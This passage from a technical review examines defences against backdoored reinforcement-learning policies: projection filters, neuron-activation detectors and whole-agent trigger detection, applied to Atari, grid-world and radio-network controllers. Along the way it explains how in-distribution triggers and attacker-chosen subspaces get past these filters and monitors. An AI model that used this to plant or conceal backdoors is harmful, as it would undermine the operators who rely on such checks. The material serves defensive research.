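### What the guarantee assumes

Bharti and colleagues prove a limit on how much return the filtered policy can lose when it chooses from a fixed list of actions. The proof depends on assumptions about the trigger, the policy and the data.

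The trigger must lie entirely within the discarded directions, so that P(s + trigger) = P s, as in the second row of the table. The attacker may still change the trigger at every step in response to everything that has happened so far. The observations that the policy receives must also have a limited average size, although an occasional trigger can be very large. A defender can't check the condition on direction, because the attacker chooses the trigger's direction.

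The policy must be smooth, meaning that similar observations lead to similar action probabilities:

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖₂

The left side adds up the differences in the probabilities of all the actions, and L is a constant. The proof needs this condition because the filter also shifts clean observations slightly, and smoothness limits how much those shifts change the action probabilities. The condition also means that a trigger must have a length of at least 2/L to switch the policy from certainty about one action to certainty about another, since the left side is 2 in that case.

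The proof assumes that clean observations stay within a bounded range along the discarded directions and have no heavy tails. It also assumes that the backdoored policy acts optimally on every observation that occurs in clean operation. On other observations, only smoothness constrains the policy.

Under these conditions and with enough clean samples, the following holds with high probability:

loss ≤ L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

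The loss is the difference between the best possible return without a trigger and the filtered policy's return with one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that makes each step's reward count slightly less than the previous step's.

The square-root term is the loss from filtering clean observations, which removes whatever information the discarded directions carried. More data can't reduce it. The trigger adds nothing to the loss because the filter removes it. The term ε is the error from estimating the subspace with a limited sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many clean samples. The number of samples required also grows with the size of the observation and the number of directions kept. It is larger still when λ_d and λ_{d+1} are close, because a small sample can then easily rank the two directions in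 the wrong order.

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² accounts for mistakes with lasting consequences. In a toy example from the paper, a single trigger makes the agent take a step that gives an immediate reward of 1 and nothing afterwards. The correct step gives no immediate reward but leads to a long-term return of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

This factor makes the bound very loose. With γ at 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100, and the square-root term is multiplied by 10,000 × L. In the car example, the square root of the discarded variance is 0.45, so the bound is about 4,500 × L. It falls below 100 only if L is less than about 0.022. The action of a policy that smooth could change completely only between observations at least about 90 metres per second apart, which is too smooth for a useful traffic controller. The guarantee is useful in practice only when clean data hardly vary along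 the discarded directions, and Bharti and colleagues point out that the fixed part of the loss disappears when the data don't vary along them at all.

### Boxing and Breakout

Their experiments, published in 2022, come close to this ideal case. In Boxing, the policy read 32 bytes of the game's memory, eight from each of the last four time steps. One of these bytes is always zero in normal play, and the trigger set it to 255. The backdoored player then moved up to its opponent and took punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the policy read four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The trigger was a 6 by 6 pixel square near the top left corner, which made the player stand still and lose its lives.

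In both games, the filtered policy's score with the trigger present rose as the number of clean samples increased, until it matched the backdoored policy's score without the trigger. This happened within 24 samples in Boxing. In Breakout, the researchers tried between 2,048 and 36,864 samples. Each point on their curves is an average over four trials of five episodes.

Some of the improvement probably occurs because more samples let the projection keep more of each observation, in addition to making the estimate more accurate. A set of n samples spans at most n directions, so a defender with 2,048 Breakout frames keeps at most 2,048 of the 28,224 directions.

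Scores in both games fell when d, the number of directions kept, was too small or too large. When d was too small, the filter removed information the policy needed, and when it was too large, the filter let the trigger through. Bharti and colleagues kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰. The choice was easy because the eigenvalues dropped sharply after direction 24 of 32 in Boxing and near direction 20,000 in Breakout. On a moving robot, every sensor reading varies, so there may be no sharp drop to guide the choice.

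### The missing tile

In 2024, Vyas and colleagues tested the defence on Breakout with a trigger that violates the condition on direction. In Breakout, the ball knocks tiles out of a wall. The trigger was a missing tile, which looks like part of normal play but would not be produced by the game's mechanics in practice. They planted the backdoor the same way Kiourti and colleagues did in their stronger attack.

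They first repeated the test with a white square in the corner. Projection removed the square, and the filtered policy scored higher than the baseline in the clean environment. Projection did not remove the missing-tile trigger, and the player's score did not improve. These results, too, are available only as curves, and they cover one game and one in-distribution trigger.

Projection keeps patterns of missing tiles because tiles disappear all the time in normal play. The pixels of every tile vary, so the defender keeps the directions that describe a missing tile. A subspace also contains every combination of its directions, so once the clean frames show tiles disappearing in many different orders, it includes practically every pattern of missing tiles, even those the game can't produce. Projection can remove a change in a place where clean data never change, but it can't detect an impossible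 combination of ordinary changes. Many of the triggers in earlier sections are combinations of this kind, such as the cart half a metre from the centre with a motionless pole.

Vyas and colleagues also varied the number of directions kept, up to 28,000, using 32,768 clean samples. Keeping 20,000 directions neutralised the white square and preserved the player's performance, but no setting neutralised the missing tile. They saw a minor improvement beyond 25,000 directions. Better filtering can't explain it, because a larger subspace contains everything a smaller one does, so keeping more directions can only let more of the trigger through. At 28,000 of the 28,224 directions, the filter removes less than 1% of them. The improvement may be noise, or the policy may play slightly better with a more complete image.

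These results don't contradict the theorem, which covers only triggers in the discarded directions. Bharti and colleagues list this condition as a limitation, but Vyas and colleagues think it restricts the attacker to obvious triggers, which a careful attacker would avoid. Vyas and colleagues have the stronger case, because anyone who can plant a backdoor can also record clean frames, calculate the same subspace and choose a trigger inside it.

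Vyas and colleagues also report that running the defence took several days, longer than training the agent. That matters much less for controllers with a few dozen sensor values, because the eigenvectors and projections take little computation. A later section describes Vyas and colleagues' own alternative, which monitors the policy's neurons for unusual activity.

### A comparison from 2026

More recent results for projection come from *Plan2Cleanse*, which used it as a baseline for its own search-based defence. On Atari games, that defence covers one cell of the image at a time to find one that changes the policy's action when covered. During play, it uses short simulations to replace suspicious actions. The comparison also included BIRD, which retrains the policy to suppress neurons linked to the backdoor. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square, shown on 25% of the steps in Pong and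 20% in Breakout. Each Pong episode ended with the first point, so a score of 1 means the player always won that point.

| Defence | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Projection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

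Projection scored highest when the trigger was present, though its lead over *Plan2Cleanse* in Pong is within the margin of error. Without the trigger, it lowered the Breakout player's score by about 6%. The researchers gave it 12,000 clean time steps, so it could keep at most 12,000 directions, well below the 20,000 that Bharti and colleagues used. That might explain some of the drop.

The published scores for projection, including the standard deviations, are identical with and without the trigger. This could happen if the filter removed the trigger completely and the games used the same random seeds, because the policy would then receive identical inputs in both conditions. But BIRD's two scores are also identical, and BIRD doesn't filter its inputs. The researchers may have measured each defence once and entered the result twice, in which case projection's effect on clean games is uncertain.

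The comparison also tested projection on the kind of trigger it was designed to handle. *Plan2Cleanse* includes tests with crosses, checkerboards and other patches, but those tests don't include projection, and none of the Atari triggers was in-distribution. The paper classes projection as unsuitable for triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. The filter handles one observation at a time, and each observation in such a sequence can be ordinary. However, projection needs no simulator once the user has collected clean data, whereas *Plan2Cleanse* runs about 600 simulated steps for every action it replaces in Breakout and about 1,000 in Pong.

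### Projecting activations instead

The defence described so far filters sensor observations before the policy receives them. The defender can instead give the policy the original observations and use the same mathematics to filter the activations of a hidden layer before the next layer uses them.

To build this filter, the defender would record the activations h of one layer during clean rollouts, compute their mean m and covariance, and keep the leading eigenvectors. These form a projection matrix Q. During operation, the defender would replace each activation vector with

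h′ = m + Q(h − m)

and let the network calculate the action from h′. Unlike the observation filter, this requires access to the network's internals.

Filtering activations could stop triggers that filtering observations can't, because hidden units are nonlinear. A unit can stay at zero for every clean observation and become active only when two ordinary readings occur together. In the cart policy from the first section, the penultimate activations were (0.7, 0, 0.3, 1.1) at an ordinary moment and (0, 1.6, 0, 0.9) with the trigger, which made the policy push left at full force. Suppose the second unit is always zero in clean rollouts, while the other three vary freely. The filter then sets the second unit to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With the output weights (2, −1, 0.5, −1), the action becomes −0.9, compared with −1 without the filter.

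So the filter has removed the most obvious trace of the trigger but barely changed the action. The trigger also switched off the first unit, which normally pushes the cart to the right. Zero is an ordinary value for that unit, so the filter doesn't correct it. If the trigger had affected only the second unit, the filter would have restored the original action of 0.45 exactly.

Filtering the penultimate layer has a more general limit. The action is w·h + c, so only changes in h along the output weights w can affect it. The filter removes only components perpendicular to the clean subspace, so if w lies inside that subspace, the filter never changes the action, whatever the trigger does to the activations. Clean activations vary along w because the action itself varies, so at least part of w will normally lie inside. Whether enough of w lies outside for the filter to work depends on how the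 network learned the backdoor. Filtering an earlier layer avoids this problem because the later layers work from the filtered values, but it risks more damage to normal behaviour.

A limited search found no test of activation projection on a control policy. The closest method is a defence for image models in *Kill it with FIRE* (2026), which estimates the direction in which a trigger shifts the activations and subtracts that component while the network is running. The image models tested typically had at least one layer where the trigger shifted activations in a single direction, the same for every class of image, so a filter could plausibly work if the defender chose the right layer.

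However, FIRE needs triggered inputs to estimate the direction, and its results improved as more of them arrived, whereas activation projection would need only clean rollouts. But without triggered inputs, a defender can't measure which layer separates the trigger best, and would have to choose the layer some other way or filter several at once.

The Breakout policy with the missing-tile trigger would be a good first test because observation projection has already failed on it. The main measurement would be the player's score with and without the missing tile, for each layer and several numbers of retained directions. Testing a second policy with a white-square trigger would show whether any failure comes from the type of trigger or from the filter.

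## A radio network controller protected by projection

Projection worked far better in a mobile phone network than on the robots. ORAN-DEFEND, published in July 2026, adapts the method to a backdoored network controller and reports that the filter restored 100% of the lost return, even when fitted on very little clean data.

### The controller and its telemetry

A base station divides its radio spectrum among the devices it serves. Open radio access networks (O-RAN) split the base station into parts that connect through standard interfaces and can come from different manufacturers. A central controller collects measurements from the base stations and sends back settings. It runs control programs called xApps, which make a decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Some xApps contain a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an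 xApp*, expect operators to buy many xApps from outside vendors through a shared marketplace, which is one way a backdoored policy could enter the network.

The data for ORAN-DEFEND come from an older project, *ColO-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2021), which emulated seven base stations and 42 users in central Rome and recorded more than 73 hours of measurements, such as data rates and the amount of data waiting for each user. The project's own xApps decided how to share 50 blocks of spectrum among three groups of users (video, sensors and delay-critical services) and in what order to serve the users.

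The controller in ORAN-DEFEND has a simpler task: it reads eight measurements over 20 consecutive time steps, or 160 numbers, and chooses between two actions. The researchers cut one of the recorded scenarios into 16,482 such windows and rescaled each of the 160 numbers to have the same spread across windows. The network has layers of 128 and 64 units. If both are hidden layers, it has about 29,000 parameters, making it one of the small controllers.

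### What the attacker and the operator can do

In this setting, a trigger is a set of false measurements. Lacava and colleagues describe two ways to insert one. The attacker can alter the reports on their way from the base station to the controller, or use a malicious xApp to change values in a database that all xApps share. In their live test on the network emulator, the trigger made a backdoored xApp cut a video user's allocation from about 30 blocks of spectrum to 3, and the user's data rate fell by 87%.

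The operator in ORAN-DEFEND can't inspect or retrain the xApp. The operator's only resource is a trusted test cell, a base station that no attacker can reach, where it can run the xApp and record clean episodes.

### From clean episodes to a filter

The filter subtracts the average clean window, then applies the projection described in the previous section. The operator keeps the top 20 of the 160 directions. ORAN-DEFEND adds a check at every time step that warns the operator if the residual, the part of the window that the filter removes, is longer than a threshold.

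The filter cleans every window, whether or not it raises an alert. It needs about 6,400 multiplications per window, which is negligible for a controller that has at least 10 milliseconds to respond. The alert works because a trigger in the discarded directions lengthens the residual and changes nothing else.

### The reported results

The researchers planted backdoors with four published attacks, TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept, which differ in how they tamper with training. They fitted the filter on 2,048 clean windows and ran 80 episodes of 50 steps for each condition.

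The policies had a return of about 0.17 without a trigger. The trigger lowered the return to about −4.7, or −3.8 in the mildest case, and the filter brought it back to about 0.17. The researchers define recovery as the share of the lost return that the filter restores. In one case, the return was 0.170 without the trigger, −4.646 with it and 0.167 after filtering, so recovery was 4.813/4.816, or 99.9%. Recovery rounded to 100% for all four attacks. The residual separated triggered windows from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 to 1.00.

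Recovery stayed at 100% when the researchers reduced the clean sample from 2,048 to 8. It was also stable when they retained between about 10 and 80 directions, the most they tried.

### What the assumption settles in advance

In this experiment, the researchers built the trigger to lie entirely in directions that clean data do not use. This is the condition in the theorem of Bharti and colleagues, and it guarantees that projection removes the trigger completely, whatever its size and however the attacker planted it. The four attacks therefore amount to one test repeated on four differently trained policies.

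A poor estimate of the directions could still have let part of the trigger through, or the filter could have removed information the policy needed. The loss of needed information ruined the robots' performance in the experiments of Dai and colleagues, where the filter removed as little as one direction out of eleven. Here it removed 140 of 160 directions, and the return hardly changed.

However, the recovery score would not have revealed moderate damage, because the attack lowers return so much that ordinary control performance barely affects the score. If the filtered policy's return had been 0 instead of 0.17, the policy would have lost all of its normal return, but recovery would still have been above 96%.

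The attack lowers the return because the researchers penalise the harmful action. The return under attack was −0.16 with no penalty, −2.54 with a penalty of 0.06 per step, and −4.91 with a penalty of 0.12. Over 50 steps at a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.12 per step adds up to 4.74, which accounts for the whole difference between −0.16 and −4.91, so the triggered policy must have chosen the penalised action at practically every step.

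If the trigger always forces the same action, and that action is wrong at every step, then the other action is always right. A controller that ignored its measurements and always chose that other action would match the clean policy. The task would then be a poor test of whether filtering damages control, because the policy would need almost nothing from its input. Feeding the policy the average clean window at every step would settle this. If the return stayed at 0.17, the projection experiment would show that projection removes the trigger, but not that the filtered controller can still control the network.

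One of the researchers' own comparisons also suggests that it made little difference which parts of the measurements the policy received. They fitted a second filter on data in which 10% of the windows were triggered, and it also achieved full recovery. The directions it kept were on average about 79 degrees away from those of the clean filter. Two sets of 20 directions picked at random from 160 would be a little over 70 degrees apart, so the two filters had less in common than chance would produce.

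### Why eight clean samples could be enough

The theorem does not explain the result with eight samples. The number of clean samples it requires grows with 160/(1 − γ)⁴. For a discount factor γ of 0.99, this expression equals 16 billion, before including the terms for the permitted error and the gap between the kept and discarded eigenvalues.

Redundancy in the measurements is a better explanation. Consecutive reports are usually similar, so 20 readings in a row of one measurement carry far less information than 20 independent readings would. Different measurements are also correlated. In the data of Polese and colleagues, the number of data blocks sent to video users and the number of radio symbols used to send them had a correlation of 0.998. Because ORAN-DEFEND gives all 160 numbers equal variance, the total variance should be about 160. Keeping four directions leaves 42.5 of that outside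 the filter, so those four hold nearly three quarters of the variance. Keeping 80 leaves 0.69.

Because the space has so few important directions, mapping it takes few samples. In Bharti and colleagues' games, too, the sample size scaled with the dimension of the subspace rather than the number of inputs.

A filter fitted on few windows also lets hardly any of the trigger pass, because it keeps only a few directions, all from clean data. The filter might discard something the policy needs, but that risk is small if the policy needs very little.

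It is unclear what "eight" refers to, though, because the researchers call the eight both "states" and "episodes". Eight episodes of 50 steps would provide 400 windows, enough to span all 20 directions, and the result would then agree with the finding that the return was stable only from about ten directions. Eight single windows would span at most seven directions once the average is subtracted. The policy would then have worked with seven directions or fewer, which would be another sign that it hardly uses its input.

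### Triggers that break the assumption

The researchers also tried triggers that alter the measurements the policy relies on and are not confined to the discarded directions. For each attack, they computed the share of the trigger's energy in those directions. If energy means squared length, as it usually does, the square root of the remaining share is the fraction of the trigger's length left after filtering. The last column shows the results for an autoencoder, described below.

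| Attack | Energy in discarded directions | Trigger length left | Recovery, projection | Recovery, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 36% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Q-Incept | 45% | 74% | 0.1% | 96% |
| SleeperNets | 67% | 57% | 22% | 95% |
| BadRL | 98.5% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Projection failed completely against two of the triggers and almost completely against a third, even though it removed two thirds of that trigger's energy. Another table in the paper lists recovery for SleeperNets as 7.5%. The researchers conclude that the only predictor of recovery is the share of a trigger's energy that projection removes. The order of the four cases is consistent with this, but each combines a different attack with a different trigger, so they are weak evidence that no other factor matters.

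The alert failed along with the filter. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.52 and 0.62 for the first three attacks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With TrojDRL, triggered windows had smaller residuals than clean ones, so an operator watching for large residuals would have looked at the wrong windows.

Clean calibration data mattered here as well. Against BadRL, the filter fitted on clean windows recovered 99.9% of the return. The filter fitted on data in which 10% of the windows contained the trigger recovered none of it, because it had learned to treat the trigger's directions as normal.

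Two nonlinear methods did much better. A small classifier that used physical consistency checks and ratios between measurements separated triggered windows from clean ones perfectly. But it learned from labelled examples of both, and an operator who has never seen the trigger has no triggered examples. The autoencoder is a network that compresses each window to 24 numbers and reconstructs it, and the policy then acts on the reconstruction. It is a realistic option because it trains only on clean windows.

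The autoencoder's success suggests that the false measurements did not fit together the way real ones do. A network that has learned to reproduce normal windows tends to turn an abnormal one into something more normal. The autoencoder would have less effect on a trigger made of values that do occur together, such as the in-distribution triggers that Ashcraft and colleagues consider the more serious threat. Its scores also come from the same two-action task, in which any method that disrupts the trigger may get a perfect score.

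### Would a real trigger stay out of the clean directions?

Redundant measurements make the assumption plausible for a careless attacker. If the attacker changed the 160 numbers at random, about 140/160, or 87.5%, of the trigger's squared length would fall in the discarded directions, and the projection would leave about 35% of its length.

Attackers are unlikely to choose changes at random, and the simplest way to falsify a measurement, adding a constant amount to it, is also hard to filter out. Suppose, as an illustration, that the filter keeps little besides the average level of each measurement over the 20 steps. If the attacker falsifies one report in the middle of the window, only 1/20 of the change's energy lies along the level direction, and the filter removes the other 95%. If the attacker instead adds the same amount to all 20 reports, only the level changes, and the filter removes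 nothing. The reports in this dataset are 250 milliseconds apart, so if each step is one report, the attacker has to falsify them for only five seconds.

In Lacava and colleagues' tests of two triggers on xApps trained on the same dataset, abnormal values gave the attacker little advantage. One trigger set the number of connected users to 19 and a phone's report of its spare transmission power to 15. Both values are within the normal range but don't occur in the data, where the power report is always 0 or 31. The other trigger used impossible negative values for three measurements. With 1% or 10% of the training data poisoned by SleeperNets, each trigger worked 90 to 92% of the time. Projection would probably miss the first trigger if the attacker held it for a whole window, because a power report of 15 lies on the line between 0 and 31, which are both common in clean data.

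Some attackers might still choose directions that projection removes. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that hides its trigger in the least sensitive parts of the state space. If clean data also hardly vary in those directions, projection would easily remove the trigger. But low sensitivity does not imply low variance, and an attacker who knows about the projection can choose insensitive directions in which clean data vary more.

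The test cell is another weak point. ORAN-DEFEND took its calibration and test windows from the same recorded scenario, but a real test cell may carry different traffic from the live network. In the data of Polese and colleagues, the correlation between the transmission rate setting and the amount of waiting data was −0.56 for video users and −0.2 for delay-critical ones. A filter fitted on one mix of users could therefore distort the measurements of another and raise false alerts.

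The xApp of Lacava and colleagues would make a harder test. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and chooses among 21 ways of sharing the spectrum. The right action depends on demand, so a filter that removed too much would lower the return. TrojDRL never worked more than 1% of the time on this xApp, so SleeperNets would be the better attack, with the in-range trigger held for the full window.

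## Watching a grid-world agent's neurons while it runs

Projection misses a trigger when every part of it also occurs in clean data. After their missing-tile trigger got past the projection filter in Breakout, Vyas and colleagues looked for triggers in a policy's activations instead, in the same 2024 paper. Their detector records each neuron's normal range during clean rollouts and raises an alarm when too many neurons are outside their ranges.

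### A cross made of lava

The experiment used a grid world, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent must reach a green goal square on the far side of a line of lava with a single gap in it. Stepping into lava ends the episode. The line, the gap and an extra row of three lava squares change position in every episode. The agent sees seven squares ahead and three to either side.

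The trigger appears when the extra row crosses the line of lava to form a plus sign. Every square in it is ordinary lava, so only the arrangement is unusual. The researchers trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent over 60 million frames with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They rewarded the backdoored agent for entering the lava when the plus sign was present, much as they rewarded it for reaching the goal when it wasn't. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. The paper doesn't report how often the trigger sent the backdoored agent into the lava.

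### Comparing the cross with the goal

Because the cross and the goal earned similar rewards, the network might have treated the cross as another goal, with similar activations for both. To check, Vyas and colleagues recorded 256 neurons in the actor, the part of the network that chooses the action. They collected 3,682 samples from 1,000 episodes with the goal in view and 3,219 from 1,000 episodes with the cross in view.

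A Mann-Whitney test compared the two sets one neuron at a time, ranking the values from both sets together and checking whether one set tended to rank higher. Many neurons differed significantly (p < 0.05), and some responded much more strongly to the cross than to the goal.

With so many samples, however, a tiny difference is enough to pass the test. If the samples were independent, a neuron would pass once a random value from one set exceeded a random value from the other about 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for identical sets. The researchers' plots include neurons that passed although their two distributions barely differ. The test is also too lenient because samples from the same episode are not independent. In addition, 256 tests at this level would produce about 13 significant neurons by chance.

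The comparison also can't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of a different scene. A lava cross and a green square are different inputs, so a clean agent's activations would differ between them too. The researchers had already trained a clean agent, and testing it on the cross would have shown how much of the difference comes from the backdoor. A detector can work without identifying the cause, as long as the cross produces activations that clean episodes don't. But if the clean agent reacts in the same way, the detector is finding unusual scenes and would also flag harmless ones.

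### The detector

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the agent through 10,000 episodes without the trigger and record the activations.
2. For each neuron, find a low and a high percentile of its recorded values, such as the 2nd and the 98th. The values in between are the neuron's normal range.
3. While the agent runs, count the neurons that are outside their range.
4. If the count exceeds a threshold, flag the episode as abnormal.

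Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could start a fallback, such as handing control of a car to a human driver.

Pairing three low percentiles (0.5, 1 and 2) with three high ones (98, 99 and 99.5) gave nine detectors, each tested with thresholds from 1 to 80. The best detector used the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It caught 92% of the triggered episodes and raised a false alarm in 3% of the clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94.

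The threshold is necessary because clean activations leave their ranges too. If each range runs from the 2nd to the 98th percentile, each neuron is outside its range in 4% of clean samples, so about 10 of 256 neurons will be outside at a typical moment. If the neurons varied independently, more than 20 would be outside in well under 1% of clean samples. But neurons that respond to the same feature leave their ranges together, so a rare but harmless scene can produce a high count. Such scenes probably cause most of the false alarms.

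Counting neurons also limits which triggers the detector can find. In the cart example from the first section, only one unit left its usual range when the trigger appeared, so the detector would count one neuron, no matter how far outside the range it was. The detector also ignores unusual combinations of ordinary values and can't detect activations that are unusually close to the average, so it would miss the trigger if individual neurons behaved like the activations in Dai and colleagues' Hopper and Walker2D tests.

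### What the result rests on

These figures all come from one backdoored agent, and a second lava agent might give quite different scores. Gong and colleagues found that the same trigger and poisoned data left an obvious trace in some policies and none in others. The agent also chooses among a few discrete moves, whereas a walking robot's motor commands change continuously. The robot's neurons probably cover most of their range with every stride, which would leave less room for a trigger to push them outside it.

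The researchers also picked the best setting by comparing scores on triggered episodes, which a defender wouldn't have. A defender could still set the threshold from clean rollouts by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, but couldn't tell which percentiles would work best against an unknown trigger. This probably made little difference here, because most of the nine detectors had an area under the ROC curve above 0.95.

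The paper gives its highest area under the curve as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results section, a small gap compared with the other uncertainties. The neuron counts are more puzzling, because the paper describes an actor with 256 neurons but a detector built on 64. With 64 neurons, thresholds of 64 and above could never set off an alarm at a single time step, so the detector either used all 256 or added up counts over several steps.

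That second possibility matters, because an alarm helps only if it comes before the agent reaches the lava. With 3,219 samples from 1,000 episodes, the cross was probably in view for only about three steps per episode. Vyas and colleagues say that their detectors can prevent malicious actions, but they measured how well the detectors classified episodes. They didn't connect an alarm to a fallback and count how often it kept the agent out of the lava.

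Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard, a 2026 detector that doesn't read activations, scored lower on average across its seven games, but the tasks and triggers differ, so the comparison doesn't show that reading activations works better.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

The published F1 score of 0.94 holds only if about half of the episodes contain the trigger. With equal numbers of triggered and clean episodes, a detector that flags 92% of the triggered ones and 3% of the clean ones has a precision of 0.92/(0.92 + 0.03), or 97%, and an F1 score of 0.94. Real triggers would be much rarer, so the table shows how the same detector would do at other rates.

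| Share of episodes with the trigger | False alarms per triggered episode | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 77% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 3 | 24% | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 300 | 0.3% | 0.006 |

In the last row, one episode in 10,000 contains the trigger. The detector catches that episode 92% of the time, but it also raises about 300 false alarms on the other 9,999. A warehouse robot that makes 100 runs a day would stop for a false alarm three times a day and encounter the trigger once in 100 days. Its operators would probably switch the detector off, or stop investigating alarms, long before the trigger appeared.

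A defender could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would also catch fewer triggers. To have only one false alarm for each triggered episode at this trigger rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to 0.01%. Then 10,000 clean rollouts would contain about one false alarm, far too few to set the threshold reliably. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on the fallback. If the robot can slow down for a few seconds and carry on, 3% may be acceptable, but a fallback that needs a person each time would soon become expensive.

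### In-distribution triggers in four environments

Vyas and colleagues adapted their lava task from work by Ashcraft's group, which has since trained backdoored agents on a much larger scale. That group's 2025 study covers four environments, three of which use in-distribution triggers. The table shows how many agents reached 95% success.

| Environment | Trigger | Clean agents that learned the task | Backdoored agents that learned the planted behaviour |
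|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | a constant added to every input number, or multiplied by it | 415 of 450 | 242 of 450 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | lava squares in a cross or an arrow | 496 of 496 | 99 of 741 |
| Colorful Memory | a pattern of wall colours | 90 of 180 | 242 of 360 |
| Robot car | two moving obstacles in fixed positions around the car | 240 of 240 | 239 of 240 |

The LavaWorld trigger is the exception. Normal inputs in that task are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the trigger adds between 20 and 200 to each or multiplies it by 10 to 24. A defender watching the agent run could catch nearly all of these triggers by checking whether the inputs are in the normal range, without looking at the neurons.

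The cross in Randomized LavaWorld can't be detected that way. It is also hard to train an agent to respond to the cross, even though 622 of the 741 backdoored agents learned the ordinary task. Vyas and colleagues' agent learned to respond to a similar cross, so it may have come from one of the luckier training runs.

The cross can also appear by chance. Each layout has ten lava squares placed randomly on an 11-by-11 grid. By simple counting, about one layout in 1,800 contains a cross if the 11-by-11 size includes the outer wall, and about one in 9,000 if it doesn't. A defender who records 10,000 supposedly clean episodes would therefore expect between one and six of them to contain the trigger. So few samples would hardly change the neurons' normal ranges. If the cross triggered the backdoor, though, the agent would probably walk into the lava, which a well-trained agent almost never does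 here. Inspecting the few failed episodes might then expose the backdoor without a detector.

In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object at the start, walks down a corridor and has to pick the matching object at the end. The trigger makes it pick the other one. The main trigger is a pattern of nine coloured wall squares. With six colours there are about 10 million possible patterns, so random testing is unlikely to find the right one. The triggers are out of view by the time the agent picks an object, so the network must keep the information in its memory until then. That could give a detector that monitors the neurons several steps in which to notice the trigger.

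The robot car's trigger lasts several steps too, because the obstacles keep their positions relative to the car as it moves. Ashcraft and colleagues point out that obstacles may be in these positions by chance at any one moment, but that a long series of such moments may never occur naturally. A detector that analyzes several steps together might therefore find a trigger that looks ordinary at each step. Vyas and colleagues' detector doesn't use the order of events within an episode, and they suggest studying patterns over time in future work.

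Ashcraft and colleagues didn't test any detector on their agents. They leave defences to future work, along with the question of whether longer training makes a backdoor easier or harder to detect.

### Judging the whole agent before use

A competition to detect backdoors in trained agents had already used some of these environments. It was part of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA launched in 2019 and that Reese and colleagues describe in their final report. Teams submitted software that took a trained network as input and returned the probability that it had a backdoor, and the organisers ran the software on networks the teams had never seen.

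NIST, the US government's standards institute, used reinforcement learning in two 2023 rounds of its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. The July round provided agents trained on LavaWorld, a known percentage of them poisoned. The August round used Randomized LavaWorld with the cross as the trigger. Majurski (2023) announced in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard* that NIST would release the training agents in stages, starting with a single example. At first, teams could hardly train a detector on the new agents, so they had to rely on what they had learned from other agents.

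*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that transfers in this way. Using only ordinary states, it measures how strongly an agent's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. The outputs are the scores for each action and an estimate of future reward. Each response is a derivative, and the table of all the derivatives for one state is called a Jacobian. A LavaWorld observation has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, and the agent has three possible actions and one reward estimate, so each state gives 4 × 147 = 588 derivatives.

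The method calculates these for a set of clean states, adds a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions, and feeds everything to a second network trained on agents known to be clean or backdoored. The second network's output doesn't depend on the order of the states. The method is based on the idea that a backdoored agent values some situations wrongly. In one example from Reese and colleagues, a clean agent facing lava had inputs that counted against walking into it, while the backdoored agent had no such inputs.

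The area under the ROC curve was 99% in the July round and 98% in the August round, where the method was not tuned for the new environment. These figures measure how well the method ranks whole agents, so they aren't directly comparable to the score of Vyas and colleagues' detector, which ranks episodes of one agent. They also need not contradict the experiments of Ma and colleagues, in which backdoored policies running without the trigger looked just like clean ones in a plot of their activations, because two networks can respond the same way to a state and still respond differently to small changes in it. For example, two cart policies might both push with a force of 0.45 at one moment, while moving the cart by a centimetre changes the push by 0.01 in one and by 0.1 in the other.

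The method can work only if the backdoor affects these responses on clean states. Suppose a backdoor relied entirely on a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero and becomes active only when the trigger is present. On clean states, the unit's output would stay at zero when the inputs changed slightly, so it would contribute nothing to the derivatives and the method would miss the backdoor. The high scores suggest that the backdoors in these two rounds weren't completely hidden in this way, possibly because the agents had to learn to seek out lava in some episodes and avoid it in others.

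That also makes the transfer between the two rounds less impressive than it sounds, since both backdoors sent the agent into lava. A harder test would be a backdoor that makes the agent pick the wrong object, as in Colorful Memory, or one that reverses the robot car's goals. Acharya and colleagues also report in their abstract successful transfer to modified network architectures.

The method needs many agents already known to be clean or backdoored. Vyas and colleagues note that the TrojAI challenge provided 300 models for training and testing, and they argue that users in fields such as autonomous driving couldn't afford to train so many. A large company or a public testing laboratory might be able to, and could then check agents for many buyers. The seller could also withhold the part of the network that estimates future reward, since an agent needs it only during training, and the checker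 would then have only the action scores to work with.

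## Does network size decide whether a trace appears?

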